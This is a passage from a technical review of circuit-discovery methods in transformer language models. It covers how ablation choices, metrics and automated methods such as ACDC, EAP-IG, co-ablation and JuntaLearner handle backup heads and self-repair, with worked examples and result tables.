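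An example shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Both average 3, so the original method, which averages before dividing, gives a score of 100%. Scoring each sentence separately gives 300% and 60%, which average 180%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence, but a reader couldn't tell that from either average. On the real IOI data, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting worst cases as well as averages.

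They also argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that work that out. Averaging over similar sentences leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric.

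A reader of their online summary replied that a clear enough question determines which ablation is correct. For example, a researcher who wants to learn how to reproduce a behavior from scratch should use zero ablation. One of the team agreed and said this was what they had meant. Studying self-repair means asking what the model can do after losing its usual mechanism, so the researcher also has to ablate heads inside the circuit.

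### Removing whole circuits from newer models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed whole circuits from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, for six tasks including IOI, addition and science questions. They scored each component's importance on 1,000 examples per task using two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP. For the main results, a task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. One set of circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another of individual MLP neurons.

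Removing many components can damage a model even if none is specific to the task. They therefore compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

They also measured a specificity gap, which is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is removed. The table gives averages over all models and tasks, first with zero ablation and then with mean ablation.

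| Circuit units and method | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Removing a task's EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP blocks caused a large drop in accuracy, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. These circuits share many components, mostly MLP blocks. In one Llama model, all six task circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. If a removal takes out components that every task needs, the model fails whether or not it has backups for the steps specific to one task. A large drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a circuit is complete.

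Neuron circuits were much more specific than circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but less consistent. Under EAP-IG, the task circuit covered only 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example, compared with 89% of the selected heads and MLP blocks. The main conclusions held under both ablation methods, so they do not depend on using zero as the replacement value. They may still depend on the model's size and the simplicity of the tasks.

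IOI was an exception to the pattern for neurons, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Self-repair could explain this, but the circuit could also contain the wrong units. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B favors the second explanation. Li and Subramani built circuits from features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between examples.

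Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

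The circuits still did the tasks when everything outside them was replaced with average activations over the general training data. This is a more demanding test than averaging over sentences from the same template, because the replacement values retain less information about the task. Performance fell severely when the circuits were ablated and the rest of the models left intact. That is good evidence against a backup that could fully replace a circuit, but it does not rule out partial backups, or backups for only some of a circuit's parts.

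The researchers also used one circuit to predict the full model's mistakes. The circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should weaken the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This supports their account of the mechanism without relying on ablation scores.

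Even so, Gao and colleagues call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness and write that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect to train frontier models this way.

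## Can automatic circuit discovery find backup components?

Standard methods for finding circuits automatically tend to miss backups because they score each connection while the primary components are still working. Newer methods do better by removing several components at once, but the one with the most direct evidence needs the researcher to name the primary components first. All of these methods are also hard to check because the IOI circuit is the main case with documented backups.

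### Testing connections one at a time

Automatic methods treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge from one node to another means that the second reads the first one's output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, too many to examine by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which prunes this graph as follows:

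1. The researcher chooses prompts that elicit the behavior, matching corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ.
2. ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one by one, from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones.
3. To test an edge, it replaces the value on that edge with the value from the corrupted prompt. Edges it has already removed stay corrupted.
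4. It removes the edge permanently if KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ.

Here G is the full model, H is the graph that remains at that point, and KL divergence measures how far H's predictions are from G's. The algorithm keeps an edge only if removing it raises the divergence by at least τ.

The team compared ACDC's results with circuits found by hand for five tasks. On one task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the hand-found circuit, and recovered all five types of component. On IOI, it matched the published circuit better than two older pruning methods did, and every head in the team's example circuit belongs to the published one. The results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny models built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts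 but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

On IOI, ACDC also never recovered the negative name movers when it used logit difference as its metric, because removing a head that lowers the correct answer's logit improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. A circuit without these heads leaves out part of the self-repair.

Backups, by contrast, go missing because ACDC can discard a head when another head supplies the same answer. In the toy case, either of the two always-on heads can supply the answer alone. ACDC tests the later head first and discards it, because removing its edge to the output changes nothing while the earlier head still supplies the answer. ACDC then keeps the earlier head, because nothing is left to replace it. The finished circuit matches the model perfectly but contains only one of the two heads,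 and the testing order determined which one. In GPT-2 small, this order puts the backups at a disadvantage, because ACDC tests most of them before any of the name movers.

If a backup is idle in the clean run, ACDC discards it in either order. Like head B in the toy case, the backup writes nothing on either prompt, so swapping its value on one for its value on the other has no effect. Cutting the primary head's edge to the output doesn't activate the backup, because the separate edge from the primary head to the backup still carries the normal value. The model therefore loses the answer, and ACDC correctly keeps the primary head. Cutting single edges prevents this kind of self-repair from hiding the primary head, but the backup never responds during the test.

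### Estimating the effects with gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges from just two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

EAP = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The score multiplies the change in the edge's value by the loss's sensitivity to that change.

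Sensitivity at a single point can be misleading. For example, a model's score might rise one-for-one with an edge's value until the value reaches 1, and then stay flat. If the value is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge lowers the model's score by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge an attribution of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this problem with EAP-IG, short for EAP with integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over m inputs spaced evenly between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

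EAP-IG = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

Here z and z′ are the clean and corrupted input embeddings. The researchers set m to 5. In the invented case, if the edge's value changes linearly with the input, its five values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at two of these values and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. This gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

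Neither formula can detect the idle backup in the ACDC example. The backup's output is the same on both prompts, so the first factor is zero and the score is zero whatever the gradient is. Similarly, Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant head can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model, in which case no score based only on those measurements can tell them apart.

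### Overlap or faithfulness?

Earlier studies often judged an automatic method by how much its circuits overlapped with hand-found ones. Hanna and colleagues found that this overlap can be misleading. EAP and EAP-IG circuits both shared many nodes with the hand-found circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. A circuit can contain most of the right heads and still fail if it lacks a connection that carries necessary input to them.

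They measured faithfulness by corrupting every edge outside the circuit and normalizing the result:

normalized faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

In this formula, m is the circuit's score, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. If the full model scores 3 and 0, a circuit that scores 2.55 is 85% faithful. They aimed for that level using only 1–2% of the edges. They ranked edges by the absolute size of their scores so that components that oppose the answer could stay in the circuit.

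Switching from overlap to faithfulness makes it harder to tell whether a method finds backups. The published IOI circuit includes eight backups, so a method that misses them gets a lower overlap score. Missing them does not lower its faithfulness score, because the primary heads keep running during the test. But overlap can only measure whether a method finds backups that researchers have already identified, and Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits probably miss important edges.

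The circuits are also less stable than a single result suggests. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) reran EAP-IG and related methods on three tasks and three model architectures. They resampled or paraphrased the prompts, added noise to the interventions, and changed settings such as the type of ablation. Small changes often produced circuits with substantially different edges. Redundancy may contribute, because when either of two heads is enough for the task, a slight change in scores can replace one with the other in the circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits vary.

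### Removing the primary heads first

One remedy is to combine noising and denoising, as *Rethinking circuit completeness in language models* (Chen et al., 2025) does. The paper divides circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Noising finds the inputs to AND gates, and denoising finds the inputs to OR gates. In an ADDER gate, where each input contributes its own share, either method finds both inputs. Gong and colleagues describe the approach as a way to recover the redundant, OR-like paths that standard discovery can omit. The combination still misses an idle backup, which fits none of the three gate types.

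Gong and colleagues instead look for heads that become more important once the primary heads are gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, gives each head u the score

growth(u) = E(removing u after S is gone) − E(removing u from the intact model)

S is the set of primary heads, and E measures how much the model's output changes. E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. An idle backup scores high because it has no effect in the intact model but a large effect after S is removed. A head that has the same effect in both cases scores about zero.

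They tested the method on IOI, with the three name movers as S. The first column of results below is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. For the other two columns, they added each method's eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups and measured incompleteness, the gap between the circuit's and the full model's losses when the name movers are removed. They also removed the same eight heads and the name movers from the full model, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one left by removing the documented backups and the name movers.

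| How heads are ranked | AUC | Incompleteness | Difference from removing the known backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effect (co-ablation) | 0.941 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Effect after removal, without the subtraction | 0.758 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Best gradient score from the intact model | 0.665 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| At random | about 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

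A version of EAP-IG adapted to score heads reached an AUC of only 0.581. Comparing the model before and after the removal seems to matter more than how the method measures the change, since the difference between gradient scores calculated in the two states reached 0.938. Even so, only four of the eight documented backups were among co-ablation's top eight heads.

Adding co-ablation's top eight heads cut incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, lower than the documented circuit's 0.30. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed cut it further, to 0.18, but removing those heads matched the effect of removing the known backups much less closely than removing co-ablation's heads did. A circuit can therefore reproduce the size of the model's response without containing the right heads. Co-ablation's match was not especially close either, at 0.99 logits compared with 1.24 for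 random heads, although it matched the full output distribution much better than random heads did. This incompleteness test is narrower than the original criterion because it covers only the removal of the name movers.

The researcher has to supply the primary set, and it has to be roughly right. Supplying just one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.74. When Gong and colleagues instead used sets of three other heads that matched the name movers in depth and in how much damage removing them caused, the AUC averaged about 0.40, which is worse than chance.

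The labels also favor this kind of method, because the 2022 team identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads took over. To check for this bias, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set of five heads using only the intact model's attention patterns, weights and direct contributions. Co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, though three of the five heads were already documented backups. The check also shows that these backups can be partly detected in the intact model. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96 on the original labels, but a researcher has to know what a name mover does to think of that test.

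The evidence is weaker for components other than the IOI backups. Repair was measured directly by freezing individual heads after removing four kinds of primary head. Co-ablation's scores correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the main induction heads together with the heads co-ablation selected did more damage than removing them together with random heads. On average, though, a gradient method that used only the intact model did about equally well.

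### Pinning later components

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) point out that co-ablation needs a known primary circuit, while the gate-based method assumes in advance what forms the interactions can take. They borrow an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so comparing the outcomes with and without it suggests that her throw had no effect. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

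In a model, the researchers corrupt a set of heads while holding some later components at their clean values:

pinned effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, heads corrupted, later components pinned)

The method averages over many choices of components to pin, because the right choice isn't known in advance. On IOI, ordinary noising gave the primary name movers a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, the reverse of their order of importance in the intact model. With pinning, the name movers' score rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

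Pinning corrects the primary heads' scores, but it does not reveal an idle backup, because corrupting that backup has no effect whether or not later components are pinned. The search method JuntaLearner looks for backups without needing to know the primary heads first, by corrupting many heads together. It samples sets of heads and learns which heads tend to appear in the sets that do the most damage. It then repeats this with smaller sets, from 20 heads down to one in GPT-2 small. Corrupting a primary head and its backup together can do far more damage than corrupting each separately, so the backup gets credit it would not get if tested alone.

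The team compared JuntaLearner with other methods on 15 combinations of model and task. One measure, which they call kill, is the performance lost when the circuit is removed and the rest of the model can respond. Unlike faithfulness, it penalizes a circuit for leaving out a working backup. Each score below is an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits. Specificity subtracts the average damage to other tasks.

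| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG, signed scores | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than exact noising of single heads, although it was at least four times faster on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. These default settings pin no components, so pinning cannot explain their results. Pinning all eligible later heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. The scores probably fell because pinning blocks ordinary indirect effects as well as self-repair. With every later head pinned, the test is close to the path patching used in the original IOI study,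 and it underestimates the importance of heads that work by influencing other heads.

### A search that found no backup

A search for backup components can also find none. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models, from GPT-2 small to 4-billion-parameter models, choose between living and nonliving continuations. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" should continue with an inanimate cause. The circuits EAP-IG found were at least 85% faithful and used 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 and 7–13% in the other models.

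These circuits were stable, with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 across three samples of prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues found instability. The results may differ because Punzo and colleagues used a single sentence template and selected prompts on which the models clearly succeeded.

They then deleted each circuit and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. The best new circuit in any model was less than 0.1% faithful. When they deleted only the 20 most important edges, the best new circuits were 2–6% faithful.

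The second test is more informative because it leaves most of the model in place. Cutting the 20 connections had already reduced the full model's faithfulness to 1–6%, so little performance remained for a new circuit to explain. On this task, the rest of the model did not make up for the loss.

That result does not rule out every kind of backup. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and a backup for a later step might need it too. The team also cut connections rather than disabling whole components, so, as in the ACDC example, a backup may not respond if it still receives the primary component's normal output. Punzo and colleagues add that redundancy could be spread over too many connections to form a compact circuit, or that detecting it could require different prompts or a different objective.
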